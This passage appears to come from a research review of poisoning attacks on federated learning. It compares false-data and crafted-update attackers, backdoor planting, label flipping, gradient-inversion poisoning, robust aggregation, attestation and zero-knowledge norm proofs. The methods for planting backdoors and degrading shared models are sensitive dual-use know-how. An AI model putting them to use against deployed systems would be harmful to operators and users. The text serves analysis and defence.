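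The figure of 2,000 makes the attack look easier than it is, for several reasons. Each image came with a full list of ten probabilities instead of a single label, so an ordinary client would have to submit each image many times with different labels to get the same effect. The pixel values could also fall outside the range of a real image. When Farhadkhani and colleagues forced the values into that range, the attacker needed about 100,000 images, even with only two honest clients. Because convergence was slow, they also started training close to the model they expected it to reach. Their experiment therefore confirms where training would settle, but gives little evidence of how many rounds it would take. Finally, the target was a model that gets every digit wrong, which is very different from a backdoor.

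### Where the equivalence stops

The counter-gradient attack failed on the same digits when Farhadkhani and colleagues changed the penalty from $\lambda\|G-\theta_i\|^2$ to $\lambda\|G-\theta_i\|$. Under the squared penalty, a client whose model is ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard. Without the square, every client pulls with strength $\lambda$ at any distance, so in the one-weight example ten honest pulls toward 0 outweigh one pull toward 55. The server then behaves much like one that uses the geometric median or norm bounding.

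The equivalence still holds despite this failure. The theorem also covers the unsquared penalty, where it implies that if no converging gradient attack can reach $X$, no dataset can either. But the failure does mean that the other half of the result, in which a single client takes over the shared model with false data alone, depends on a server that lets one client's influence grow without limit.

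Deep networks are a more serious obstacle because two units in a layer can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing the function the network computes. No amount of labeled data can distinguish the original weights from the swapped ones, so the second condition of the theorem generally fails. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest applying the theorem to the last layer alone, with the earlier layers trained beforehand and frozen. The client then trains a linear classifier on the frozen layers' features.

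They tried this with ten honest clients on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-type network, again with a target that shifted every class by one. The gradient attack and the model attack transferred without difficulty. For the data attack, however, they gave the training program made-up feature vectors instead of images, which they acknowledge is not quite data poisoning. A real client would have to find an image that the frozen layers turn into the required features, which is possible for some networks and may be impossible for others.

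The attacker also has to know what the honest clients would send if the shared model were at $X$. Farhadkhani and colleagues get this information by running the gradient attack first. A client that can only change its data would have to estimate it, perhaps by imitating honest clients using its own data.

### Turning gradients into images

Since the theorem gives no dataset for a deep network, some researchers search for one directly. They choose a target gradient and adjust the pixels of a few images until training on those images produces a gradient close to it. Geiping (2020) did this for centralised training in *Witches' Brew*. The poisoned images had correct labels and looked almost unchanged, but they made newly trained networks misclassify one chosen test image, even on the full ImageNet dataset. FLIP, by Jha and colleagues, takes a similar approach but changes only the labels.

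Those attacks aim at a narrow change. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked whether false data can also ruin a deep network altogether, as crafted gradients can. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because an attacker who writes gradients could respond to the model at every step, while the data poisoner had to prepare its data once and for all. So they let both attackers start afresh at every training step, with knowledge of the current weights and of the aggregation rule. Neither attacker could see the honest examples in the batch, and both worked from a separate sample of similar data. At each step, the data attacker does the following:

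1. It computes the gradient that honest data would give, using its own sample.
2. It designs a malicious gradient. One version reverses the direction of training, another is perpendicular to it so that training stalls, and a third adds small shifts in the manner of *A Little Is Enough*.
3. It searches for images and labels whose gradient resembles the malicious one as closely as possible, and submits them.

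The search in step 3 comes from privacy attacks that reconstruct someone's training images from the gradient those images produced. In those attacks a solution must exist, but a poisoner designs its own gradient, and there may be no image that produces it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than the weights of a typical network, so most gradients don't correspond to any single image.

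Bouaziz and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with two common training methods, under both plain averaging and Multi-Krum. They report that the data attacks were weaker overall than the gradient attacks they imitated, but the most damaging did the same kind of damage. Poisoned examples making up as little as 1% of the training data could reduce a network to random guessing. Their main result holds even when the attacker can submit only valid images, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255.

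If 1% of a batch is poisoned and the server averages the gradients, the poisoned gradient has to be 99 times as long as the average honest gradient, and point in the opposite direction, just to halt training. Two things probably allow valid images to produce such a gradient. The gradients of honest examples partly cancel one another, so their average is much shorter than a typical single gradient. An image designed against a particular network can also activate its internal features far more strongly than a natural photograph does, which lengthens the gradient.

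The setting is easier for an attacker than federated learning usually is. A client that trains as instructed usually makes several passes over its data before sending an update, and an image designed for one set of weights no longer produces the intended match once the first local step changes them. The client would have to swap its images between steps or design them for a whole sequence of steps. The attack also needs the current weights, which someone who only feeds false data to an app does not have.

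### What changing only the labels can do

Peng and colleagues start with a weaker attacker. In their example, an organisation trains a spam filter on its users' reports, and hackers who control some of the accounts mark spam as legitimate mail. The hackers choose the labels but do not write the messages. The malicious clients otherwise follow the training procedure, and every client holds the same number of examples.

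An attacker who only flips labels can change the last layer's gradient only by a limited amount. An example with features $h$ contributes $(p-e_y)h^{\top}$ to that gradient, so changing its label from $y$ to $y'$ changes the contribution by $(e_y-e_{y'})h^{\top}$. For a given $h$, this change has length $\sqrt{2}\,\|h\|$, whatever the model's weights or the false label. If a client averages its examples' gradients, flipping any number of labels shifts this part of its update by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of its longest feature vector.

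Peng and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for softmax regression, the linear classifier with this loss, and assume it for other models. Let $A$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient, and let $\xi$, which measures heterogeneity, be the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and that average. When each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order. For example, a client with only 3s labeled as 3 then has a gradient about as far from the average as a client with 3s labeled as 6.

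They measure the damage by the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' loss, averaged over the rounds of training. It would fall to zero if training reached and stayed at a stationary point of that loss. With a fraction $\delta$ of clients poisoned, some error remains however long training goes on. The table gives the bounds for highly heterogeneous data and their values at two malicious fractions, ignoring constant factors. Centered clipping limits how far each client's message can lie from a reference point, and FABA repeatedly discards the message farthest from the average.

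| Rule | Bound on the remaining error | 10% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.010\,\xi^2$ | $0.16\,\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ | $4.0\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.020\,\xi^2$ | No guarantee above one third |
| Centered clipping | $\delta\,\xi^2$ | $0.10\,\xi^2$ | $0.40\,\xi^2$ |
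| Best possible for any rule | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.010\,\xi^2$ | $0.16\,\xi^2$ |

Plain averaging has the same bound as the best possible rule at every malicious fraction, which is what Peng and colleagues mean by "order-optimal." The last row applies to rules that cannot tell in advance which clients are malicious. The trimmed mean's bound is only about one and a half times that of plain averaging when 10% of clients are malicious, but 25 times when 40% are.

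These are ratios between bounds, and the constants matter. In the proof for the trimmed mean, the bound also contains a factor that grows with the number of honest clients. With nine honest clients, the factor is 81, which far outweighs the differences at 10%. A rule with a high bound may still perform well, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

### Ten workers, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues ran more practical experiments, but they measured general accuracy and included no backdoor. In the main tests, one poisoned client out of ten either reversed the order of its labels or gave each image the label that was least likely under the current model. The data were divided among the clients evenly, moderately unevenly, or with one class per client.

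For softmax regression on handwritten digits, averaging was clearly the worst rule when the data were divided evenly. With moderately uneven data, the best rules were FABA and LFighter, which looks for traces of label flipping in the output layer. When each client held one class, every rule fell well short of an unattacked model, but averaging did best. A small neural network on the digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave the same result with one class per client, and the trimmed mean failed altogether. With evenly divided data, nearly every rule, including averaging, kept the two networks close to normal accuracy. Averaging generally still did best with one class per client when two or three of the ten clients were poisoned.

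The one-class case is unusual because the poisoned client holds all the images of its class. No client has correct labels for that class, so no aggregation rule could teach it to the model correctly. Excluding the poisoned client would therefore gain little, even if a rule identified it perfectly, and excluding an honest client by mistake would lose another class.

A finer test used the small network on digits and divided the data among clients with a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller $\beta$ makes the clients' data differ more. The table gives the accuracy for some of the settings. The poisoned client reversed all its labels in every row except the last.

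| Data | Averaging | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 5$, nearly even | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| $\beta = 0.03$ | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| $\beta = 0.01$, extremely uneven | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| $\beta = 0.01$, no labels changed | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |

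Averaging does best only in the most extreme of the attacked settings. At $\beta = 0.1$, where the data is already very unevenly split, it is 11 points behind FABA and LFighter. Averaging did better against the weaker attacks that Peng and colleagues also tested. When the poisoned client flipped only a fifth of its labels at $\beta = 0.05$, averaging reached 94.7% and LFighter 88.5%.

The last two rows also suggest a different reading of the result from the one in the paper's title. With extremely uneven data, averaging lost 9.5 points to the attack, the trimmed mean 7.5 and LFighter 5.2. Averaging still finished ahead because the other rules were already discarding honest clients' contributions, and so scoring lower, before anyone flipped a label. An operator with data like these may still prefer averaging, but more because the robust rules do worse even without an attack than because averaging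 withstands label flipping.

### Why robust rules can still be the right answer

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, make nearly the opposite recommendation. They show that defending against clients that can send anything (called Byzantine) is not excessive even if real attackers can only falsify data, in the sense that a rule built for the stronger attacker is also as good as any rule can be against the weaker one.

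The proof has two halves. First, with $f$ of $n$ clients training honestly on arbitrary false data, no method in a broad class that includes stochastic gradient descent can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here the error is the excess loss of the final model, $\zeta^2$ bounds the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. Second, the trimmed mean, combined with momentum (each client sends a running average of its gradients), achieves an error of the same order even when the $f$ malicious clients can send any update. Data poisoning alone can therefore cause unavoidable error of the same order as update poisoning.

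A simplified version of the lower-bound argument shows why. Suppose that nine clients have data that point to the value 0 and one client has data that point to 10. If the tenth client is honest, the best shared value is the average, 1. If it is poisoned, the best value is 0. The server receives the same ten updates either way, so it must give the same answer, which is off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. The attacker can create this uncertainty without crafting an update, by supplying data that an honest client might have had.

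The equivalence theorem of 2022 similarly implies that if $F$ of $N$ clients are malicious, no personalised learning method can guarantee a shared model closer to the honest average than $F/(N-F)$ times the greatest distance between two honest clients' preferred models. This holds even if the malicious clients only falsify their data. The limit is 0.11 of that greatest distance with 10% of clients malicious and 0.67 with 40%. With half of them malicious, no guarantee is possible.

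The error of order $f/n$ here and the error of order $\delta^2$ in Peng and colleagues' table differ mostly because they use different measures of heterogeneity, since $\delta$ and $f/n$ are the same quantity. The first uses the average squared distance from the mean, and the second uses the square of the greatest distance. In the example with nine zeros and a 10, these are 9 and 81. A tenth of 9 is 0.9, and a hundredth of 81 is 0.81. So the two formulas nearly agree when one client among many is unusual, which is the case that makes the problem hard.

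Farhadkhani and colleagues also consider honest clients whose data are partly corrupted. If an attacker can falsify $b$ of the $m$ examples on every client, the added error is of order $(b/m)\cdot(\sigma^2/\mu)$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much gradients vary within one client's data. This term does not depend on how much clients differ from one another. Therefore, if clients differ more from one another than examples do within a client, an attacker with a fixed number of false examples does more damage by filling a few clients with them than by spreading them over all clients.

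### What each proof lets the attacker choose

The four results can be reconciled by considering how far a single client can shift the global model and what an attacker needs to shift it further.

| Work | Model | What the attacker chooses | Limit on one client's pull | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | Convex, personalised | Inputs, labels and number of examples | None under the squared penalty | Data match any converging gradient attack |
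| Bouaziz and colleagues | Deep networks | Inputs and labels, afresh at each step | Whatever valid images can produce | Data can ruin the model but are weaker overall |
| Peng and colleagues | Proof of the limit for softmax regression, tests on small networks | Labels only | Fixed by the clients' inputs | Averaging is order-optimal if data differ enough |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024 | Losses with no false minima | Whole datasets, without restriction | None | Robust rules are optimal against data poisoning too |

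The best aggregation rule depends on whether a malicious client's influence is limited. If a client can submit any number as a label, such as 2,751, one example can ruin an average, and the server needs a rule that ignores extreme values. But if labels are classes and the client cannot change the inputs, its update stays within the range of honest clients' updates, and a rule that discards extreme values mostly discards honest updates.

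The number of examples matters only when it changes a client's weight, as it does in the summed loss of the equivalence theorem and in ordinary federated averaging if the server weights clients by the amount of data they report. Peng and colleagues give every client the same number of examples and the same weight, so an attacker gains nothing by adding data to a client. A server that caps dataset size brings its clients' weights closer to equal.

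An attacker who can choose inputs as well as labels can regain much of the influence lost to a cap on dataset size. A false label shifts the gradient in proportion to the length of the feature vector, so making that vector a hundred times as long shifts the gradient a hundred times as far. The one-point regression attack does this directly, with an input that grows with the number of clients. Bouaziz and colleagues' attack searches for valid images that produce long feature vectors inside the network. An attacker who can only relabel the pictures already on a phone can't use either method.

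Stamping a trigger on an image changes the input, but a small patch of pixels leaves the input vector's length almost the same. In softmax regression on raw pixels, a client that stamps and relabels images is therefore about as limited as one that only flips labels. In a deep network, the patch might strongly activate features in later layers, particularly if the attacker designs it to do so, as in A3FL and IBA.

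### Backdoors in deep networks

None of these proofs settles whether false data can plant every backdoor in a deep network that a crafted update can. Peng and colleagues' guarantee concerns error on the honest clients' own data, and a backdoor for inputs that no honest client holds need not raise that error. If every honest client's pictures of planes are correctly classified and the Southwest planes that Wang and colleagues used appear nowhere in the honest data, a model that calls those planes trucks can have a remaining error of zero. Averaging can therefore be order-optimal and still let the backdoor in. The 2024 guarantee for robust rules has the same limit because it also concerns the honest clients' loss.

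The work on gradient inversion comes closer, but it has a different goal. Reversing the direction of training requires a gradient that natural examples never produce, whereas ordinary mislabeled examples already produce a gradient in roughly the direction a backdoor needs. Under plain averaging, the data-only attacker's main problem is that the update is too small. The question is whether valid images can produce the same gradient at ten or a hundred times the length without ruining the main task. Bouaziz and colleagues' result at 1% suggests that at least the length is attainable.

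When the server clips updates, a crafted update no longer benefits from its size, but the attacker can still choose its direction, as in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*. An attacker could search for images and labels that reproduce that paper's planned update when the client runs the prescribed program, including its several local passes. If the search succeeded, the attacker could get most of the 26 points that planning gained on unevenly split CIFAR-10 without altering the update directly. The theory doesn't rule this out, and with 3,072 numbers per image and several hundred images per client, the attacker would control more than a million numbers.

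## Which attacker does a deployed system have reason to expect?

Falsifying data takes much less access to a phone than crafting an update does, so an operator may face many more attackers who falsify data than attackers who craft updates. Whether the extra power of a crafted update matters in practice depends partly on the size of that difference.

### What each attack demands

An attacker needs only ordinary phones with the unmodified app to falsify training data. When a keyboard learns to predict the next word, the label of each example is the word the user typed next. An attacker can therefore plant false labels by typing a chosen sentence many times, or by having a script type it. The app does the training, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model.

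To write the update directly, an attacker has to compromise the app or the operating system on every phone it uses. Shejwalkar and colleagues list three ways to do this: buying phones at about $25 each and removing their security restrictions, renting a network of hijacked devices, or hijacking devices through a flaw in a popular app. The attacker must then evade antivirus software and Android's own abuse checks, and needs engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks change.

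An attacker with access to a large share of the phones could make money more directly than by poisoning the model, for example by stealing bank logins. An insider at the app's maker could have that access, but would probably control the server too, and most defences assume an honest server.

### Two threat models out of eight

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attacker by three properties: whether it can alter model updates or only training data, whether it can see the shared model, and whether it adapts during training or prepares the attack once. They consider only two of the eight combinations practical.

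They rule out update poisoners who cannot see the model, because breaking into a phone to alter its updates also reveals the model. They rule out attackers who can see the model but only falsify data or never adapt, because these attackers could mount a stronger attack. They also rule out data-only attackers who adapt without seeing the model, since such attackers have nothing to adapt to. Two attackers remain: a data-only attacker who falsifies data once without seeing the model, and an update poisoner who sees the model and adapts.

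This leaves out a plausible mixed strategy, in which an attacker reads the model on a few hijacked phones, uses it to design poisoned images, and puts those images on many unmodified phones. If the server picks 2,000 of 100 million phones in each of 5,000 rounds, a hundred hijacked phones would receive the model about ten times in total. That is too few for an attack that responds to every training step, but it might be enough to design a trigger.

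Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that data-only attackers control at most 0.1% of clients and update poisoners at most 0.01%. For an app with a billion installations, that means one million and 100,000 phones, respectively. Earlier work on untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%, and 25% would mean 250 million phones.

The two limits are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions among experts, and the tenfold difference between them is especially uncertain. At the same price of $25 each, a million unmodified phones would cost $25 million, ten times as much as 100,000 phones to hijack. Data poisoning is therefore cheaper only if the attacker can recruit users or feed false data to phones it does not own.

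### One client in a thousand, or in ten thousand

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated both attackers in untargeted attacks, which aim to lower general accuracy. They split handwritten characters (FEMNIST) among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000 and shopping records (Purchase) among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | False data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
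|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

According to the paper's introduction, crafted updates did more damage than false data on every dataset, with a tenth as many clients. But in its results section, false data did more damage on FEMNIST, with a loss of about 5 points compared with about 2 for crafted updates. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

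The scoring of the attacks also makes plain averaging look safer than it is. The reported accuracy is the highest that the model reached in any round. Under plain averaging, the attackers multiply a crafted update by a factor as large as $10^{20}$, so the first such update that the server accepts destroys the model. With 50 clients per round, 500 rounds and 0.01% of clients malicious, the server would select a malicious client 2.5 times on average, and the chance that it selects none is about 8%. In most runs, the reported accuracy is therefore probably the highest that the model reached before the first attack.

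An operator who tests the model after every round could notice a drop in accuracy and go back to an earlier version. The operator would get no such warning of a backdoor, because it leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

The small rounds also protect the simulated model. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a malicious client appears in about one in 200 rounds of 50 clients, while a round of 5,000 has a 39% chance of including at least one. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that larger rounds help update poisoners under plain averaging but make no noticeable difference to the other attacks.

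### Simple rules and caps on data

Norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean removed nearly all the damage. With 1% of clients malicious, either attack lowered accuracy by less than a point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest crafted attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Models lost no accuracy with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and less than 5 points with norm bounding.

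Norm bounding is recommended because it takes about as much computation as averaging. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients. Some other rules lower accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy, while averaging reached 86.6%.

They also recommend limiting how many examples each client can train on. The strongest label-flipping attacks on averaging used 20,000 examples per malicious client on FEMNIST and 50,000 on CIFAR-10, while the average honest client held about 20 and 50, respectively. When each malicious client used at most 100 times as many examples as the average honest client, false data had almost no effect under the robust rules at realistic fractions of malicious clients. Under averaging, the effect depended on the dataset.

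Shejwalkar and colleagues also report negligible losses on FEMNIST at 1,000 times the average, or 20,000 examples. Elsewhere in the paper, the same number of examples causes a loss of about 5 points, so the exact benefit of a cap is unclear.

A cap on how many examples the app will train on can work against a data-only attacker, because that attacker doesn't modify the app. An update poisoner can ignore the cap. A cap would also do little against a backdoor that needs few examples, such as the one Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted with 27 images of green cars.

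### Banks and hospitals

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider update poisoning unrealistic when the clients are institutions. The attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and keep access throughout training, or persuade an institution to breach its contract. So they tested only false data from the institutions' own customers or patients. In a simulated federation of 50 institutions, these attacks had negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread out or concentrated in a few institutions.

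Those tests measured general accuracy. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (2023) found that an ordinary backdoor planted by one client worked in a federation of institutions but lost its effect in a phone-like federation, where that client did not take part in every round. An institution is more useful than a phone for planting a backdoor, though it is harder to compromise.

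The same paper tests an attack that needs no malicious client. The attacker plants the backdoor in the pretrained model that all clients start from. The attack succeeded in both kinds of federation, although it was weaker on images than on text.

### Backdoors at these fractions

Two of the four people who wrote the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues worked at Google, which runs Gboard. The study's main limit, though, is that it covers only untargeted attacks. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, while untargeted label flipping fails even when there is no defence.

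The green-car illustration gives a rough idea of what the two fractions mean for a backdoor. Suppose each round averages 2,000 phones, no honest client's update counteracts the backdoor, and the limit under norm bounding is again twice the length of an honest update. The table gives the time until the model rates bird as likely as car.

| Attacker | Malicious phones per round | Plain averaging | Norm bounding |
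|---|---|---|---|
| False data, 0.1% of phones | 2 | About 690 rounds | About 690 rounds |
| Crafted updates, 0.01% of phones | 0.2 | 5 or 6 rounds | About 2,500 rounds |

Under plain averaging, the update poisoner needs to be selected only once. Under norm bounding, the data-only attacker sends weaker updates but has ten times as many phones as the update poisoner, which more than makes up for the difference. Training on phones can run for thousands of rounds, so either attacker might succeed if nothing counteracts it.

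Honest clients could easily stop the data-only attacker. In the rough model of malicious and honest clients competing, an attacker controlling 0.1% of phones fails if more than about 0.1% of phones hold correctly labeled examples of the same input that influence the model as strongly. The backdoor therefore has to use a rare input. The crafted attack under plain averaging is not limited to rare inputs, though honest clients would gradually remove its backdoor between malicious rounds.

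*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) extended the work on untargeted attacks to backdoors and compared the two attackers directly under norm bounding. The experiments used handwritten digits with 30 clients per round and CIFAR-10 with 40. The server limited the length of each update to 1.5 times the round's median. The crafted attack came from *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* and plans for later rounds.

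For a backdoor on common inputs, such as reading every 7 as a 1, the crafted attack mostly failed when the attacker controlled about 5% or less of the clients in a round. Its success rate passed 50% when the attacker controlled 26.7% of them on the digits and half of them on CIFAR-10. Lycklama and colleagues report that mislabeled data stayed "within at least 60%" of the crafted attack's success, which most likely means it succeeded at least three fifths as often. They conclude that, under norm bounding, a crafted update is little better for the attacker than honest training on poisoned data, but three fifths could still leave a considerable gap.

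Backdoors on rare inputs succeeded. With one malicious client in every round, a backdoor on European-style 7s reached 50% success after 75 rounds, and one on Southwest Airlines planes reached it after 500. Adding a pixel pattern to common inputs also made them much easier to attack, because the pattern made them rare. Mislabeled data was again perhaps at least half as effective as crafted updates, and equally effective when the backdoor inputs were random noise.

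One malicious client in every round of 30 is 3.3% of the round, 33 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow an attacker who can only poison data. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be present that consistently, which is true for small rounds. In rounds of 2,000 phones, an attacker who controls 0.1% of all phones is present 86% of the time, although its updates have much less weight.

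Later papers on backdoors assume very different numbers of malicious clients. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) warns that the limited success of earlier attacks could give a "false sense of robustness". Its attacker controls relatively few devices, and uses reinforcement learning in a simulated federation to train a policy for attacking the real one. *DOPA* (2025) reports backdoors from a single client that takes part only occasionally. That client's share depends on the size of the federation. Among a hundred clients it would be 1%, ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a data-only attacker. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) allows the attacker just under half of the clients, which is a useful stress test for a defence but implausible for a federation of a billion phones.

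### Forcing an attacker back to false data

An operator can also use device attestation to try to stop clients from sending arbitrary updates. The phone's hardware signs a statement that its operating system is unmodified and the app is genuine, and the server rejects phones that cannot produce one. This takes little computation, but it also excludes honest people with modified or unsupported phones. Because attestation checks the phone rather than the update, an attacker who fools it can still send any update.

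Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that checks of this kind keep fake clients out of production systems. They say that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before using federated learning.

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor whose contents the phone's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. If the training program runs there and the hardware signs the result, the server can verify that the prescribed program produced the update, so the attacker can choose only the training data. However, training has to fit within the limits of that hardware, and the attacker has physical possession of the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

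A cryptographic proof of the whole training run would give the same guarantee without special hardware, but it would take much more computation. Existing systems prove only weaker properties of the finished update.

### Proofs that an update is small enough

In the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, each client hides every weight $w$ of its update in a pair of numbers,

$$\left(g^{w}h^{r},\ g^{r}\right)$$

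where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a secret random mask. Recovering the exponents from one pair is infeasible. Multiplying the pairs from all clients adds up their exponents, so the server can recover the sum of the weights once it learns the sum of the masks, without seeing any single update.

Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof that every weight, or the length of the whole update, is within the server's limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. A proof about length also has to show that each weight is small, because the arithmetic starts again from zero after a very large number and a huge weight could otherwise pass as a tiny one.

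The proofs require a lot of computation and communication. Proving the length of an update with 262,000 weights took 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 on a weaker one. Each client sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. At that rate, each client would send nearly 3 GB per round for a model with ten million weights.

Checking the individual weights can take much less computation if the server checks only a random subset. The client first commits to its whole update, and the server then picks which weights the client must prove. Lycklama and colleagues assume that an effective attack must break the limit on at least 0.5% of the weights, and this check very rarely misses a violation that large. The table gives the time per round with 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues estimated the two largest figures for full proofs instead of measuring them.

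| Model | Weights | Secure aggregation alone | Proof for every weight | Proof for a random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, small | 62,000 | 2 s | 251 s | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, large | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s | 131 s |
| Text generation | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s | 1,114 s |

This reduces only computation, since clients still send about 25 times as much data as under secure aggregation alone. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less.

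The proof leaves the direction of the update free, so an update poisoner keeps that advantage over a data-only attacker.

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows more general checks. The server can publish any test that a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications can express, such as a limit on an update's length or a comparison with an update computed from public data. The clients then use secret sharing to check one another's updates.

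Suppose two clients' values for one weight are 7 and 5. The first hides its 7 in the line $7+3x$ and gives three holders one share each, the line's values at $x=1$, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The second uses $5+2x$ and gives the same holders 7, 9 and 11. One share reveals nothing about the weight, but two determine the line. If each holder adds its two shares, the sums are 17, 22 and 27. These lie on $12+5x$, so the server learns the total of 12 without learning either client's value.

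The real system uses more complicated curves, so that malicious clients who pool their shares still learn nothing. It also corrects the errors when some of them send false shares. The clients can check each proof in this shared form, and the server leaves out any update that fails. This works if fewer than about a third of the round's clients are malicious.

With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a simple digit classifier took 2.4 seconds per training round and was as accurate as one trained without an attack. The timing tests used updates of only 1,000 numbers by default. Each client's work grows with the size of the model, the number of clients and the number of malicious clients the system must withstand.

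Roy Chowdhury and colleagues guarantee that honest updates stay in the sum by assuming that every honest update passes the test. A strict test could exclude honest clients with unusual data.

### Why none of these checks the labels

None of these methods checks the training data. If a genuine phone trains inside protected hardware on pictures of green cars labeled as birds, it passes every check, because the program ran correctly, the update can have an ordinary norm, and the server never sees the pictures.

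A general test in the style of Roy Chowdhury and colleagues could compare the update with one computed from the server's own clean data. Like FLTrust, which also scores updates against trusted data, it could then miss a backdoor on inputs that those data lack.

A deadline for returning updates, which Dao and colleagues suggest against slow attacks, also ignores the labels.

### When the server sees only a sum

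Under secure aggregation, the server cannot run Krum or the median itself because it sees only the sum of the clients' updates. If three updates add up to 6, it cannot tell whether they were 1, 2 and 3 or −4, 0 and 10.

In principle, the participants could compute those rules jointly in encrypted form. Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive, because this would need general-purpose cryptography between all clients. Using two servers that do not share information would reduce the overhead. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call that unrealistic, since a second company would have to do half the work on a model it may not want. People in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set up such arrangements, even with an outside non-profit as the second party.

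Norm bounding avoids most of the problem because each client can prove the length of its own update without using anyone else's. The server can set the limit from the median of the clients' reported lengths, which stays reliable while fewer than half of the clients lie. The reported lengths reveal a little about each client, which Lycklama and colleagues consider acceptable. Norm bounding is therefore the rule that fits best with secure aggregation, and it also removes most of the advantage of a crafted update.

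### What operators use, and what has happened

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use, citing systems from Google, Apple, IBM and WeBank. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues still gave Gboard, Siri and WeBank as examples of deployed federated learning. The statement about averaging is five years old, and operators may since have added limits on update size or other checks without publishing them. For a system that still uses plain averaging, one hijacked phone that passes the server's checks is a more serious threat than a thousand phones with false data, at least until the server stops selecting it.

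Shejwalkar and colleagues cite security incidents of other kinds, including a report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019 and large password thefts. They argue that password thefts are a poor guide to poisoning, because a thief needs only brief access, while a poisoner has to change an institution's systems and keep access to them. The Facebook figure is less reassuring because it shows how easily attackers can create fake participants where a service does not tie each account to a genuine device.

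Lycklama and colleagues write that norm bounds have already stopped untargeted poisoning in "real-world adversarial scenarios". They support this by citing the study by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which simulated both the clients and the attacks.
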